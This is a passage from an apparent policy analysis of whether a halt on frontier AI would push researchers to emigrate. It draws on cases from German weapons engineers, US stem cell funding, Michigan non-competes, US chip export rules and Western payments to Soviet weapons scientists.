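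The United States would also lose more from exit limits than China does because its labs and universities rely more on researchers from abroad. In Ma and Yang's sample, only 118 of the 4,174 researchers who worked in China, or about 3%, had taken their first degree elsewhere. In the United States it was 2,300 of 3,514, or about 65%. China can therefore tighten its exit rules without deterring many foreigners. An American exit rule would discourage foreign researchers from coming, and those already in the country would have good reason to go home as soon as Congress began to debate it.

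## Did scientists move abroad when their field was restricted at home?

A ban on frontier AI would give researchers a reason to leave, because their work would be illegal at home and might still be legal elsewhere. German engineers were in that position after both world wars. American stem cell scientists faced a milder restriction in 2001, when the federal government refused to fund much of their work but did not ban it. Some people left each time, but the restriction was seldom the only cause.

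### German aircraft, submarines and tanks after 1919

The Treaty of Versailles barred Germany from having an air force, submarines or tanks. The Allies also stopped Germans from building civil aircraft until 1922, and for four more years they limited how fast and how high new ones could fly. German designers carried on much of the forbidden work abroad, but few went there on their own initiative.

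Companies led the move abroad in submarine design. The Krupp and Vulcan shipyards set up a design office in The Hague in July 1922 to get round the treaty. The office's chief engineer was Hans Techel, who had run Krupp's submarine design team since 1907, according to the military history site Weapons and Warfare. The German navy secretly helped to fund the office, which designed submarines for Turkey, Finland, Spain and the Soviet Union. In June 1935 Britain agreed that Germany could have submarines again. Eleven days later the German navy commissioned its first new one, built to a design that the Hague office had already tried out in Finland.

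The German government did more to push aircraft manufacturers abroad. It offered money to the few that had survived the war if they opened foreign branches, to preserve their know-how, according to the aviation history group ADL Luftfahrthistorik. Junkers went to Russia and Sweden, Rohrbach to Denmark, Dornier to Switzerland and Italy, and Heinkel to Sweden.

German tank designers moved abroad the least. Krupp, Rheinmetall and Daimler-Benz built prototypes inside Germany and called them tractors. The army then shipped the prototypes to a secret school near Kazan in the Soviet Union, where German crews tested them from 1929 to 1933. But some German engineers designed tanks in Sweden, at a firm under German control.

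The best-known person to leave was the aircraft maker Anthony Fokker. He smuggled what remained of his German factory into the Netherlands on six trains of 60 wagons each, according to the website Fokker History. But Fokker was a Dutch businessman taking his own company's property home, not an engineer looking for a job.

Some engineers who stayed in Germany had legal work designing civil aircraft. The government supported civil aviation with credits and loan guarantees, according to the history site HistClo, but the industry was small. The historian Nagamine counts 3,284 aircraft built by German firms from 1920 to 1932, whereas the Nazi government's first big programme called for more than 4,000 in two years.

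The treaty caused many of these moves, so they count as flight. But controls on individual engineers would hardly have stopped them, because the German government would have had to enforce the controls and it was helping to pay for the moves. Germany had signed the treaty under threat of invasion and wanted to keep the skills it was supposed to give up. A state that joined an AI halt just as reluctantly might also set up research abroad. The MIRI draft forbids states to fund such work, but inspectors would still have to detect the funding.

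### A research ban with a register

After the Second World War, the Allied Control Council restricted research through Law No. 25, *Control of Scientific Research* (1946), which is probably the closest precedent for the researcher controls in the MIRI draft. The law banned applied research on some subjects, including applied nuclear physics, aerodynamics, aircraft engines, rockets and ship construction. Applied research on certain other subjects needed written permission from the commander of the occupation zone.

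Basic research stayed legal unless it was mainly military or needed installations valuable for military work. The restriction on installations is similar to a limit on compute, since a physicist could think about a subject but could not build the equipment to test her ideas on a large scale.

Each laboratory had to report to the zone commander every four months on what it was studying, who was in charge and who was paying. It also had to register all its research and technical staff. The Allied Control Council set penalties of up to five years in prison or one to fifteen years of hard labour. In serious cases a court could impose the death penalty or hard labour for life. But under the law, past work on weapons was not in itself a reason to dismiss or punish anyone.

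The Allies applied the law. The CIA's intelligence note *Research Establishments* describes a complete set of laboratory reports from the US zone for 1946 to 1948. When West Germany got its own government in 1949, the occupying powers kept control of civil aviation and disarmament-related research (Federal Register, 1949). West German companies could not build aircraft again until 1955.

It is hard to say how many people left because of Law No. 25, since the largest groups of specialists did not choose freely. In May 1946 Stalin secretly ordered German missile work and its experts moved to Russia, and his secret police planned the deportation (Smithsonian Magazine's *The Rest of the Rocket Scientists*). The Soviet authorities took more than 2,000 specialists that October. The United States recruited about 1,600. Germany was also in ruins, so an aircraft designer would have struggled to find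 work there even without the ban.

Many of those who stayed changed trades. Messerschmitt's company made sewing machines and later bubble cars, and Heinkel's made scooters.

Kurt Tank, who had designed the Fw 190 fighter at Focke-Wulf, left Germany. He talked to the British, the Chinese Nationalists and the Soviets before accepting an offer from Argentina in 1947. He travelled on false papers, and dozens of former colleagues joined him at a state aircraft institute in Córdoba. Their jet fighter, the Pulqui II, flew in 1950. Two test pilots died in crashes, money ran short, and Argentina never put the aircraft into service.

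The team broke up after a coup removed President Juan Perón in 1955. Some members went to the United States, and Tank took a smaller group to India, where they designed another fighter, the HF-24 Marut. It first flew in 1961, and India built nearly 150. But India never obtained an engine as powerful as the one Tank had planned for, so the Marut was slower than he intended.

Tank's first move was probably an escape from the ban at home, or close to one. His second can't have been, because West Germany had regained the right to build aircraft the year before he went to India. He could have gone home, but India offered him the chance to lead a new fighter project. If an AI regime relaxed its rules after ten years, the researchers it had lost might likewise be busy elsewhere.

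### Rocket engineers in Egypt

President Gamal Abdel Nasser of Egypt hired German and Austrian specialists to build missiles and jet aircraft. The rocket engineers Wolfgang Pilz, Paul Goercke and Kleinwächter arrived in 1960. According to Brügge's amateur technical history, *The missile development program in the UAR Egypt*, they brought designs based on early French rockets and wartime German ones. Riegler (2016), in *Agenten, Wissenschaftler und Todesstrahle*, dates the arms programme from 1958 to 1969 and finds that Austrians were especially important in aircraft production.

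Law No. 25 no longer applied, so these engineers were not escaping a ban on research. But West Germany had promised its allies in 1954 not to make long-range missiles, so engineers who wanted to build large rockets had few openings there. Some of the recruits had worked in space research in Stuttgart, so Brügge's description of them as unemployed does not fit them all.

In July 1962 Nasser announced four successful tests of missiles that could supposedly hit any part of Israel, according to the Jewish Virtual Library's *Operation Damocles*. The missiles flew but had no effect on any war, and the engineers never developed a reliable guidance system for them. The programme's jet fighter flew in 1964 but never entered service.

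The West German government first asked the scientists to come home. Eugen Sänger, a well-known rocket scientist, said it asked him and his colleagues in October 1961. He went back, but most of the others stayed (Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *German Scientist Admits He Built High Space Rocket for Egypt*). Sänger thought that about three highly skilled space scientists remained in Egypt, along with a dozen of lower standing. The West German parliament discussed a law against such work abroad but never passed one, and Riegler describes the Austrian government as equally passive.

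Israel's intelligence service, Mossad, used violence. A German who supplied rocket parts disappeared in Munich in 1962. Letter bombs killed five Egyptians and maimed Pilz's secretary, and a gunman shot at Kleinwächter in Germany. Early in 1963 Swiss police arrested two men for threatening Goercke's daughter to make him leave Egypt, and a court convicted them. But about 500 German specialists were still working in Egypt well after that trial, according to *Five German Rocket Experts Leave Egypt; 500 Still at Work There*, another report by the agency.

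In 1964 the agency carried unconfirmed reports from Cairo that West Germany and other Western countries were now quietly offering scientists in Egypt well-paid jobs at home and elsewhere. Two of about ten rocket scientists had reportedly left, and 120 workers at an aircraft factory had reportedly given notice (*Germany Reportedly Luring Scientists from Egypt with Higher Pay*). Some of the Germans in Egypt denied that higher pay had lured anyone away.

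At first Egypt replaced the people it lost. More than 120 new German technicians and engineers arrived that winter, which left Egypt with more Germans than before (*Number of German Rocket Experts Reported Increasing in Egypt*). But in 1965 at least 80 went home within five months. *German Scientists Reported Leaving Cairo; Worked on Rockets* attributes the departures to low morale after West Germany decided to recognise Israel, a shortage of hard currency for salaries, and offers from German government and industry. Pilz then refused to renew his contract and left in secret. His team's lawyer confirmed that no German still held a senior post in the missile programme (*Egypt Loses All Major German Missile Experts; Seeks to Replace Them*).

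We can't separate the effects of threats and job offers. The worst of the violence was in 1962 and early 1963, but the larger departures came in 1964 and 1965. That timing fits the offers better, though fear may have made people more willing to accept them. Egypt was also running out of money to compete. Western governments later made a similar offer to Soviet weapons scientists, paying them to stay in civilian research.

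Egypt could easily hire new technicians but had trouble replacing the senior people. If the same were true of an outside state's AI project, a regime might do more good by making excellent offers to a dozen leaders than by tracking hundreds of engineers.

### American stem cell scientists after 2001

Embryonic stem cells can grow into almost any tissue in the body, but obtaining them from a human embryo usually destroys it. On 9 August 2001, President George W. Bush limited federal funding to cell lines that already existed. Scientists could still make new lines with private or state money, as long as they kept that work separate from federally funded work.

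Roger Pedersen of the University of California, San Francisco, became the symbol of a feared brain drain when he left for Cambridge in 2001. Vaughan (2012), writing for Stanford University, reports that Pedersen had spent part of autumn 2000 in Cambridge, and the head of the clinical school had suggested he could work there. The National Institutes of Health called him on 12 April 2001 to say it had stopped considering his grant application. Pedersen told the Chicago Tribune that he had an offer from Cambridge at almost the same time (Manier, 2007, in *A refreshing change of climate*).

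He therefore decided to leave before Bush announced the policy. He already had enough money from the biotechnology company Geron and a matching state grant, but he feared that Geron might lose interest. Britain offered stable rules, a professorship and, according to Times Higher Education's *Stem-cell exile raises hopes*, £1 million from its Medical Research Council, though he took a pay cut of about half.

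Pedersen's team stayed behind. They continued under a colleague, Susan Fisher, and UCSF arranged for them to work off campus to protect its federal funds (Technology Networks' *Nobel Prize Rockets Stem Cell Program to New Heights*). For three years, some of them travelled 30 miles to a company laboratory several times a week, often at night, because the cells needed constant care. The trips ended in 2006, when the team could use a $5 million campus centre built with non-federal money (UCSF's *Breaking Ground* (2008)).

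### Job offers, plans and moves

Aaron Levine, then a doctoral student at Princeton, tested whether Pedersen was typical. In autumn 2005 he surveyed 1,033 American scientists who worked with adult or embryonic stem cells, and 365 gave usable answers. For comparison, he also surveyed biomedical scientists in less controversial fields, and 1,029 gave usable answers.

| | Stem cell scientists | Other biomedical scientists |
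|---|---|---|
| Lab heads who thought they would probably leave their institution within three to four years | 34% | 21% |
| Junior researchers who thought so | 73% | 79% |
| Junior researchers whose preferred destination was another country | 21% | 7% |
| Share of all job offers that came from California | 34% | 11% |

The first three rows come from Levine's *Policy Considerations for States Supporting Stem Cell Research* (2006). He thinks the gap in the third row probably reflects the larger number of foreigners among young stem cell researchers, many of whom may have been thinking of going home. The last row comes from his separate paper in Nature Biotechnology, which California Stem Cell Report's *Hard Data* (2006) quotes at length.

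In that paper, lab heads in stem cell research were 5.3 times as likely as other lab heads to have had at least one job offer from abroad in the previous year. About 12% had received both a foreign and a domestic offer, but only around 208 of Levine's respondents ran labs, so that is about 25 people. BioEdge's *Are Stem Cell Scientists Migrating?* notes Levine's warning that there were too few foreign offers to draw firm conclusions. An offer also doesn't mean the scientist moved, and a young, fashionable field would attract more offers even without restrictions.

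Levine's regression partly addresses that last problem by comparing American states. Lab heads who worked with stem cells in a state with restrictive laws rated their chance of leaving 1.1 points higher on a ten-point scale, after he allowed for the field and for differences between states that affected all biomedical scientists. This is better evidence that policy mattered, but most of these people could leave a restrictive state without leaving the country, by moving to Boston or San Diego.

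Publication records from 1998 to 2008 show only a brief rise, in 2003, in the share of relocating embryonic stem cell scientists who went abroad. The rise was small enough to be chance, and it soon reversed. Over the next three years, the share who moved to California rose from about 5% to 12%. California's voters had approved $3 billion for stem cell research in November 2004. *Migration of Stem Cell Researchers to California* (2008), from the California State Controller's Office, lists scientists who came from Harvard, Rockefeller and Monash University in Australia.

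Pedersen was a prominent exception. Manier writes that Bush's policy never drove away much American talent, and that Pedersen, who was by then trying to recruit Americans to Cambridge, was getting a "brain trickle". Pedersen thought the more serious loss was invisible. Young researchers told him they had chosen other fields, which is what supporters of an AI halt would want young AI researchers to do.

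American stem cell research suffered more than the emigration figures suggest. Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, counted later papers that cited the field's founding work and compared the American share with that in RNA interference, a breakthrough of about the same age that Bush's policy did not affect. American output fell 35 to 40% below the expected level, mostly between 2001 and 2003.

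It then recovered, and Furman and colleagues found two main reasons. Researchers at elite universities, who could raise money elsewhere, recovered almost completely. Americans with partners abroad also lost less ground than those without. A scientist in Boston who shared a project with a British laboratory could keep contributing without moving abroad.

### How the cases compare with a ban on frontier AI

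| | Germany after 1919 | Germany after 1945 | Egypt's rocket engineers | US stem cell research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How complete was the ban? | Total for some weapons, partial for civil aircraft | Nearly total for aviation and rocket research | No research ban, but few chances to build large rockets | No federal money for new cell lines, other money allowed |
| Was there other work at home? | Some | Little at first | Yes, and more over time | Plenty |
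| Did a foreign host pay? | Partly, but Germany paid too | Yes, Argentina and then India | Yes, until money ran short | Yes, but at lower salaries |
| What equipment did the work need? | Offices for design, factories and test sites for the rest | Factories and imported engines | Test sites and guidance systems | A modest laboratory |
| Who moved? | Mostly companies | Some teams, besides those the victors took | About ten rocket scientists, with hundreds of other staff | A few prominent people |

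Bush's policy is weak evidence that few AI researchers would leave under a halt, because it restricted only federal funding. A stem cell scientist who lost federal money could apply to California for a grant. Under the MIRI draft, no state government or university could legally pay for a large training run, so in that respect a halt would be more like Law No. 25. But Germans in 1947 were also hungry and short of work, so Tank's departure is little evidence of what AI researchers with savings and homes would do.

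AI researchers would also have far better alternatives than German aircraft designers had. The MIRI draft would still allow medical, industrial and scientific applications, and someone who has trained language models could do many jobs in those areas without learning a new trade. Most of Levine's lab heads did not expect to leave their institutions. Those who chose a single most important factor in a move most often picked the strength of their collaborator network. Researchers who cared about frontier work for its own sake, as Tank apparently cared about designing fighters, would be the hardest to satisfy.

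In the German cases, scientists usually went where someone would fund their work. Argentina, India and Egypt each wanted a particular weapon and paid for a team to build it. Perón's fall in Argentina and Egypt's currency problems did more to break up the teams than any law in Germany. Regulators who wanted early warning that researchers might leave to escape an AI ban could therefore watch for governments and companies offering to fund such work, as well as for researchers moving abroad. They might also watch for private ventures looking for a permissive jurisdiction.

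Equipment could make the biggest difference to what a researcher can do abroad. Techel's engineers could do useful work in The Hague because a submarine design is a set of drawings, and a foreign shipyard could build the boat. Tank could design a fast fighter in India but couldn't make an engine for it. An AI researcher who moved to a state with few chips would be in much the same position as Tank. If she could rent a large cluster elsewhere, her position would be closer to that of Techel's engineers, and judging by the stem cell collaborations, she might not need to leave home. If the rules didn't control rented computing and remote work, an outside project could get much of a researcher's help without her moving.

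## Do limits on where people may work push them elsewhere?

War, money and politics influenced most of the German engineers who moved abroad, so their history can't show how much a legal limit alone would matter. Michigan provides a better test. In 1985 it began, apparently by accident, to let employers restrict where their former staff could work. Inventors could escape that limit by moving to another state. In 2022 the US government introduced a limit that was harder to escape, because it still applied to Americans in China.

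### An accident in Michigan

A non-compete agreement bars an employee who leaves a firm from joining or starting a competitor, usually for one or two years. Michigan made such agreements void in 1905. In 1985 its legislature repealed that law while tidying up its competition rules. The legislative record and interviews with lawyers suggest that nobody meant to change the policy on non-competes. Two years later lawmakers required the agreements to be reasonable, as most states do, but did not restore the ban.

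The accident is useful to researchers because it would be hard to separate cause from effect if Michigan had changed its law in response to inventors leaving. The change probably took effect quickly, since many firms have staff sign non-competes even where courts won't uphold them.

In *Regional disadvantage*, Marx, Singh and Fleming (2015) used American patents from 1975 to 2005 to reconstruct the careers of 540,780 inventors. They counted a move when an inventor's next patent came from a different employer in a different state. They compared Michigan with ten states that limited enforcement of non-competes throughout the period, including California, Connecticut, Minnesota and Washington. The main comparison ends in 1996 and covers inventors active before the change, matched on characteristics such as how often they patented.

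| Share of patents that revealed a move to a non-enforcing state | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.24% | 0.32% |
| The ten comparison states | 0.20% | 0.13% |

If Michigan's rate had fallen in proportion to the others, it would have been about 0.16% after 1985. The actual rate was twice that, but the difference was only about 16 extra moves per 10,000 patents.

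The new law may have changed where inventors went more than how many left. After statistical adjustments, the chance of moving to a non-enforcing state roughly doubled relative to the comparison states, while the chance of moving to one of the 39 enforcing states fell by almost 30%. Only about one in five of the inventors who left Michigan between 1975 and 2005 went to a non-enforcing state, so the two changes together would leave the total number of departures roughly unchanged. Redirection like this would still matter to an AI regime, because a researcher who would have moved from California to a participating state might choose an outside state instead, which would count as flight.

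Marx and colleagues tested other explanations, and their results are good evidence that the law caused the change. The effect remained when they left out moves to California, or industries that were declining in Michigan. They found no similar effect in Ohio or any other state with a substantial share of patents, and none among inventors whose employer had transferred them to another state.

The size of the effect is much less certain. The matched sample has 23,351 patents, but at the rates in the table only about 50 of them show a move, about 20 of those out of Michigan. The estimate also shrinks by about half if one assumes the change happened a year earlier or later. Marx and colleagues take this as a sign that 1985 was the year that mattered, but it may also mean that the estimate depends heavily on a few people.

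### Which inventors left

Marx and colleagues also divided the inventors into halves, first by how often later patents cited their work and then by how many people they had worked with.

| Inventors | Michigan, before and after | Comparison states, before and after | Michigan's relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| More cited | 0.27%, 0.31% | 0.26%, 0.10% | 187% |
| Less cited | 0.20%, 0.33% | 0.13%, 0.14% | 46% |
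| More collaborators | 0.21%, 0.51% | 0.29%, 0.20% | 236% |
| Fewer collaborators | 0.25%, 0.22% | 0.17%, 0.11% | 37% |

They conclude that Michigan lost some of its most valuable inventors. The evidence is stronger for well-connected inventors, meaning those with many collaborators, than for highly cited ones. The rate at which well-connected inventors left Michigan more than doubled. The rate for highly cited inventors hardly rose, and most of the 187% figure comes from a fall in the comparison states, chiefly California and Connecticut. Without those two states, the figure for highly cited inventors drops to 76%, while the figure for well-connected ones stays at about 248%.

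Inventors with many collaborators are more likely to hear about jobs elsewhere and to be known to other employers. Most frontier AI researchers probably have many collaborators, since the papers that introduce large models often list hundreds of contributors. Projects outside the rules could easily find out whom to approach.

### Why emigration is different

The main objection to using Michigan as a guide is that moving between American states is much easier than emigrating. An engineer who moves from Detroit to San Jose needs no visa and no new language, and her partner can work there too. Marx and colleagues studied moves between states partly because these differences complicate comparisons between countries. In the simple model of a researcher's choice, people are less likely to leave when moving is harder, so the Michigan figures would overstate how many researchers would emigrate in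 response to an equally severe restriction.

But a ban on frontier AI would be far more severe than a non-compete. Someone bound by a non-compete can wait a year or two, or take a job with a firm that isn't a competitor. Under a ban, she might have to wait decades, and no legal employer in the participating states could hire her for that kind of work. We can't tell from the Michigan evidence whether the longer wait or the lack of other employers matters more.

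Legal scholars also disagree about the wider research on non-competes. Barnett and Sichelman (2020), in *The Case for Noncompetes*, argue that widely cited studies fail to show that the agreements reduce mobility or innovation. Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei (2023), in *Innovation, Inventor Mobility, and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements*, used changes in many states' laws and found that stricter enforcement limited inventors' job moves and led to fewer patents. This makes it more likely that non-competes constrain inventors, but it doesn't show how many respond by leaving.

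Some people respond by changing fields. *Regional Technological Dynamism and Noncompete Clauses* (2016) examined the same Michigan reform and found that technical professionals became more likely to switch industries, and that those who switched earned less. These workers stayed in Michigan but made less use of their skills.

Even a limit that no court would enforce can keep people where they are. Evan Starr's review of the research for the Economic Innovation Group, an American think tank, describes a survey in which workers cited non-competes as a reason for rejecting a competitor's offer about as often in states that ignored such agreements as in states that enforced them. Many wrongly believed that theirs was valid. Workers became more open to competitors when researchers told them the truth, but some still feared a lawsuit or felt bound by their promise. A law against helping banned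 AI research might likewise deter some people abroad whom the police could never reach, although frontier researchers with good lawyers would be less likely to misunderstand it.

A Michigan engineer who moves to California is still party to any non-compete she signed, but California courts can refuse to enforce it, as they did in 1998 for someone who had left a Maryland firm. A country outside the rules could similarly protect AI researchers who move there from the controls they left behind.

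### Americans in China's chip industry

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted both the machines Chinese chipmakers could buy and the work Americans could do for them. The rule limited how "U.S. persons" could support the development or production of chips at certain factories in China without a licence, according to Tom's Hardware's *Two execs of China-based chipmaking tools producer resign to meet U.S. requirements*.

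"U.S. persons" are citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, anyone living in the United States, and American companies. An American engineer in Wuhan therefore needed a licence, but a Chinese colleague without U.S. citizenship or permanent residence did not.

Many of those affected were born in China, built careers in Silicon Valley and became American citizens before returning. In *US citizens at Chinese chip firms caught in the middle*, Cao reported that several senior executives had followed this path. They had homes and careers in China, so complying with the rule meant giving up a life they had already chosen. The rule took effect on 12 October, within days of its announcement, leaving them little time to prepare.

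### Counts and rumours

Nobody has published a count of how many people left. Gordon (2022), in *Biden's chip controls may force Chinese-Americans working in China's semiconductor firms*, wrote that the rule could affect hundreds of executives. Asia Business Daily's *What about US export controls* reported that at least 43 Americans held executive posts at Chinese chip companies. Both figures are for people who might have had to choose whether to leave.

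The best-documented departures are from Advanced Micro-Fabrication Equipment (AMEC), a Shanghai company that makes chipmaking machines. Zhang's *Tech war* reports that three directors, two of them American citizens, left its board some months after the rule. Yang's *AMEC senior executives with US citizenship resign, sparking concern* reports that two more senior Americans, Tuqiang Ni and Wei Yang, resigned later. The company's core technical team fell from nine people to seven. All four Americans cited personal reasons, so even here the link to the rule is only an inference.

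The evidence from other companies is weaker:

- Yangtze Memory, a large maker of memory chips, asked American staff to resign, according to unnamed sources in Fudzilla's *Yangtze Memory Technologies forces US employees to leave*. Its chief executive, Simon Yang, who held an American passport, had stepped down just before the rule came out.
- The Chinese equipment maker Naura and the Dutch firm ASML suspended American employees from work, Mezha.Media reported.
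- American suppliers withdrew staff from Yangtze Memory's factories, but BNN Bloomberg's *US Chip Suppliers Pull Back From China's Yangtze Memory After Biden Ban* could not establish whether they did so because of this rule or another restriction imposed at about the same time.

Semiconductor Digest published a claim by the research firm IDTechEx of "mass withdrawals" of American workers, and Asia Times cited Chinese media reports of many resignations. Neither gave a number. The US government later let some Americans keep working, and TechSpot's *The US is allowing some Americans to continue working* concluded that the rule would affect fewer people than first feared.

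If these accounts are broadly right, employers quickly did much of the enforcement themselves. Even Chinese companies told Americans to stop work before anyone had gone to court, perhaps because they still needed American machines or wanted to protect their staff. An outside AI lab that bought chips from participating states or sold services there might be just as cautious about hiring researchers bound by a do-not-assist duty, but a secret government project would have much less reason to be.

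### Gerald Yin's citizenship

AMEC's founder, Gerald Yin, kept his job and gave up his American citizenship. The company's 2022 annual report listed him as American, and its 2024 report, published in April 2025, listed him as Chinese. TMTPost's *China Semiconductor CEO Renounces U.S. Citizenship Amid Intensifying Tech Tensions with Washington* (2025) says the company gave no reason, but Caixin Global's *From Silicon Valley to Shanghai* (2026) links the change to the dispute over technology. Yin sold shares to pay the tax on giving up his citizenship.

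Yin is the only person in these reports whose change of citizenship appears in company records. TechSpot mentions reports that others had to give up their citizenship to stay, but it includes no names or numbers. One founder's case doesn't show how common this was, but it does show that a senior person may value his work more than his citizenship. His choice was unusually easy in some respects, because he was returning to his original nationality, his company was in Shanghai, and he could afford the tax.

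Being Chinese has also become a handicap for some founders who want American customers, and they have responded similarly. Pakistan Today's *Chinese tech entrepreneurs keen to 'de-China' as tensions with US soar* describes business owners who sought residency or citizenship abroad to avoid American restrictions and suspicion. People with enough money can change their legal status if a rule puts them at a disadvantage.

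### What would a do-not-assist duty attach to?

A researcher can escape a rule tied to place by moving, but a rule tied to nationality still applies until she changes nationality. In practice, a host country that refuses to enforce the rule can protect her even if she keeps her nationality. MIRI reads the do-not-assist duty as binding participating states "and their persons". That phrase could cover only citizens, or it could also cover residents, as the American chip rule does.

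This table assumes that the United States has joined a regime and India has not.

| Researcher | Ban tied to place | Duty tied to citizenship | Duty tied to citizenship or residence |
|---|---|---|---|
| American who works from home for a lab in India | Bound | Bound | Bound |
| American who moves to India | Free after moving | Bound until she gives up her citizenship | Bound until she gives up her citizenship |
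| Indian with a US work visa who goes home | Free after moving | Never bound | Free after moving |
| Indian who has never left India | Never bound | Never bound | Never bound |

The option of changing nationality limits how much a threat of punishment can deter researchers from leaving. In the earlier invented example, the researcher barred from her field would stay at home if she thought she had more than a 25% chance of punishment abroad. But suppose she could escape the duty by taking a new nationality, and counted that change as a loss of 15. Leaving would then be worth at least 60 to her, compared with 50 for staying, so she would leave however harsh the penalty was.

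Governments could make this harder by making the duty continue for some years after a person renounces her citizenship. Most people also can't change nationality as quickly as Yin did, since another country has to accept them. But an outside state that badly wanted a researcher could presumably offer her a passport along with the job.

### Nationals of outside states

Foreign researchers would be the largest gap in a duty based on nationality. As many as two in five of the researchers at American institutions in the 2019 NeurIPS sample may have come from countries other than the United States and China. Some will have become American citizens since. If the others' home countries stayed outside the rules, they could return there and no longer be bound by a duty that covered only citizens and residents.

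The United States had the same problem with chips. Its rule did not cover Taiwanese engineers without American status, and engineers from Taiwan such as Liang Mong-song have done some of the most important work in China's chip industry. Rhodium Group's *Slaying Self-Reliance* explains that Washington can't impose a "foreign persons" rule to match the one for its own people, so it has exempted partner countries from some controls if they adopt equivalent ones. An AI regime could similarly offer a state access to supervised compute if that state limits where its own nationals may work, even if it won't join the regime.

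A participating state could also ask foreign researchers to accept the duty by contract before they worked on sensitive topics. A former employee in Bangalore might keep her promise for the reasons Starr describes, or because she hoped to return to America. But if she broke it, an Indian court might refuse to enforce the contract, as California's courts do with non-competes from other states.

Attaching the duty to residence could discourage people from settling. An Indian doctoral student in California, for example, might turn down permanent residence so that she would not still be bound by the duty if she left.

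### Arrest and extradition

The threat of arrest that MIRI relies on is real for people who come back. Virgil Griffith, an American cryptocurrency developer living in Singapore, gave a talk in North Korea in 2019 after the State Department refused him permission to go. Federal agents arrested him when he flew to Los Angeles, and a judge later sentenced him to more than five years in prison for conspiring to break sanctions. Prosecutors said he had begun looking into buying another citizenship.

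If Griffith had stayed abroad, the government would have needed another country to hand him over. Extradition normally requires a treaty, and the conduct usually has to be a crime in both countries. An outside state that had not banned frontier AI research would therefore often have a legal reason to refuse, as well as its interest in keeping the researcher. Many countries also refuse to extradite their own citizens, so granting a researcher citizenship could protect her further.

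She would be less safe when she travelled. In December 2018 Canadian police arrested Meng Wanzhou, the finance chief of the Chinese company Huawei, at Vancouver airport at the request of the United States. American prosecutors accused her of misleading a bank about business in Iran. Canada had no equivalent sanctions at the time, so the court had to decide whether her alleged conduct would count as fraud in Canada. A judge ruled that it could, but Meng went home in 2021 after a deal with the prosecutors, and China released two Canadians it had detained days after her arrest.

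If every participating state made banned AI research a crime wherever it took place, a researcher at an outside project would risk arrest at any of their airports. The extradition rule that both countries must treat her work as a crime would no longer protect her. Prosecuting an outside state's national for work she did legally at home would be more contentious. Governments would have to argue that the research threatened their own security or classify it as a crime against humanity, an option Scher and colleagues suggest governments might explore. The researcher's home state might retaliate, as China did after Meng's arrest.

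For most researchers abroad, the realistic penalty would be getting shut out of the participating states rather than going to prison. That would be a heavy penalty for an American whose parents live in Ohio, or for anyone who wants to attend conferences there. It would matter much less to an Indian researcher who had gone home to her family in Bangalore.

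## Can pay and alternative work keep experts from leaving?

A participating state has little power to punish researchers once they have moved abroad, so it may do better to give them good reasons to stay. Western governments tried this with Soviet weapons scientists in the 1990s, on a far larger scale than the job offers that helped bring German rocket engineers home from Egypt. Scher and colleagues cite the 1990s effort as a precedent for monitoring researchers' employment and for offering incentives alongside penalties.

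### Paying Soviet weapons scientists

State funding for Russian science fell by 75% between 1991 and 1994, according to *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, a 2004 lecture by Ball and Gerber. Exit visa requirements no longer kept most scientists in the country. According to the Arms Control Association, Western governments feared that weapons experts who couldn't support their families would sell their skills to states such as Iran or North Korea.

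In November 1992 the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed to set up the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) in Moscow. A feud between President Boris Yeltsin and the Russian parliament delayed it until March 1994. According to *Science in the Pursuit of Peace* (Alessi and Lehman, 1998), a group of scientists would first propose a civilian project. If the Russian government approved, the funding countries checked the project's quality and how many of its staff had worked on weapons. The ISTC then paid tax-free salaries straight into the scientists' bank accounts, so their institutes couldn't take a share. The average project cost $320,000 and lasted 30 months.

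The ISTC had paid about 12,500 people by March 1996 and 21,000 by mid-1998. ISTC's *Fact Sheets* put the total at over 76,000 people by the end of 2017, and the grants to them at $569 million. That averages about $7,500 per person over all the years they took part.

Much of the work used skills the scientists already had. More than 40% of the first 197 projects dealt with energy or the environment, according to Gitomer (1996). Engineers who had helped design the Tu-144, a Soviet supersonic airliner, studied ways to reduce the drag and pollution of a successor. Chemists worked on drugs for Alzheimer's disease.

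Few of these people gave up weapons work. The National Research Council's *The ISTC After Two Years* (1996) reports that the grants covered about half of a typical researcher's time. Most recipients still worked for weapons institutes, and American auditors warned that they might spend the other half on weapons. The council's committee found no sign that ISTC money paid for military research, and ISTC officials said they aimed to stop such research from spreading, not to end it inside Russia. A halt on frontier AI would have to do more than stop the work from spreading, because a researcher who spent half her week on banned work would be breaking the rules even if she never left the country.

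### Where the scientists went

Many leading Russian scientists emigrated anyway, mostly to the United States, Europe and Israel. Dezhina and Graham (2002) add that thousands of others left science altogether. Moves to the United States rose sharply in the early 1990s and continued for several years, according to FREE Policy Briefs' *Does Immigration Help Diffuse Knowledge* (2014). In *Who Leaves and Who Stays?*, the economist Ina Ganguli used records of more than 15,000 Russian scientists and found that the emigrants were younger and more productive than those who stayed.

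Few weapons scientists seem to have gone to the states that worried Western governments. Glenn Schweitzer, the ISTC's first director, wrote that few had sold secrets by 2000, while tens of thousands had left their laboratories to work as traders and handymen in Russian cities (Schweitzer (2000), in *Redirection and Erosion of Russian Brainpower*).

But in late 1992, Russian officials stopped several dozen missile specialists at a Moscow airport as they were about to leave for North Korea. In 2011, press reports identified Vyacheslav Danilenko, who had spent three decades at a Soviet nuclear weapons institute, as a foreign expert who had helped Iran. He denied helping its nuclear programme and said his work at the institute had nothing to do with weapons, according to The Diplomat's *Spotting Nuclear Weapons Scientists* (2011).

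Biological weapons experts were harder to track. About 300 former scientists from Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons organisation, had emigrated, but a Pentagon adviser said nobody knew how many had gone to countries of concern. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* also describes Igor Domaradskij, a former laboratory director who was so desperate for work in 1992 that he offered his services to the Chinese embassy in Moscow.

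Experts could also pass on what they knew without emigrating. In 1998 the Russian government closed a training programme for Iranian students at a technical university in St Petersburg on security grounds (Parrish and Robinson 2000). A salary at home would not have prevented the training, since the teachers already had jobs in Russia.

Alessi and Lehman credit the ISTC with preventing a "hemorrhage" of weapons scientists, though they admit that "some people have their price". The small number of known cases fits their view but is weak evidence for it, because secret work for Iran or North Korea might never have been discovered. Other factors could also have kept the number low. Russia could still refuse passports to people who knew state secrets, as it did to the rocket company employee in the *Bartik* case, and physicists who were free to leave would usually have preferred the United States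 to North Korea, even without a grant.

### Who would work for a rogue state?

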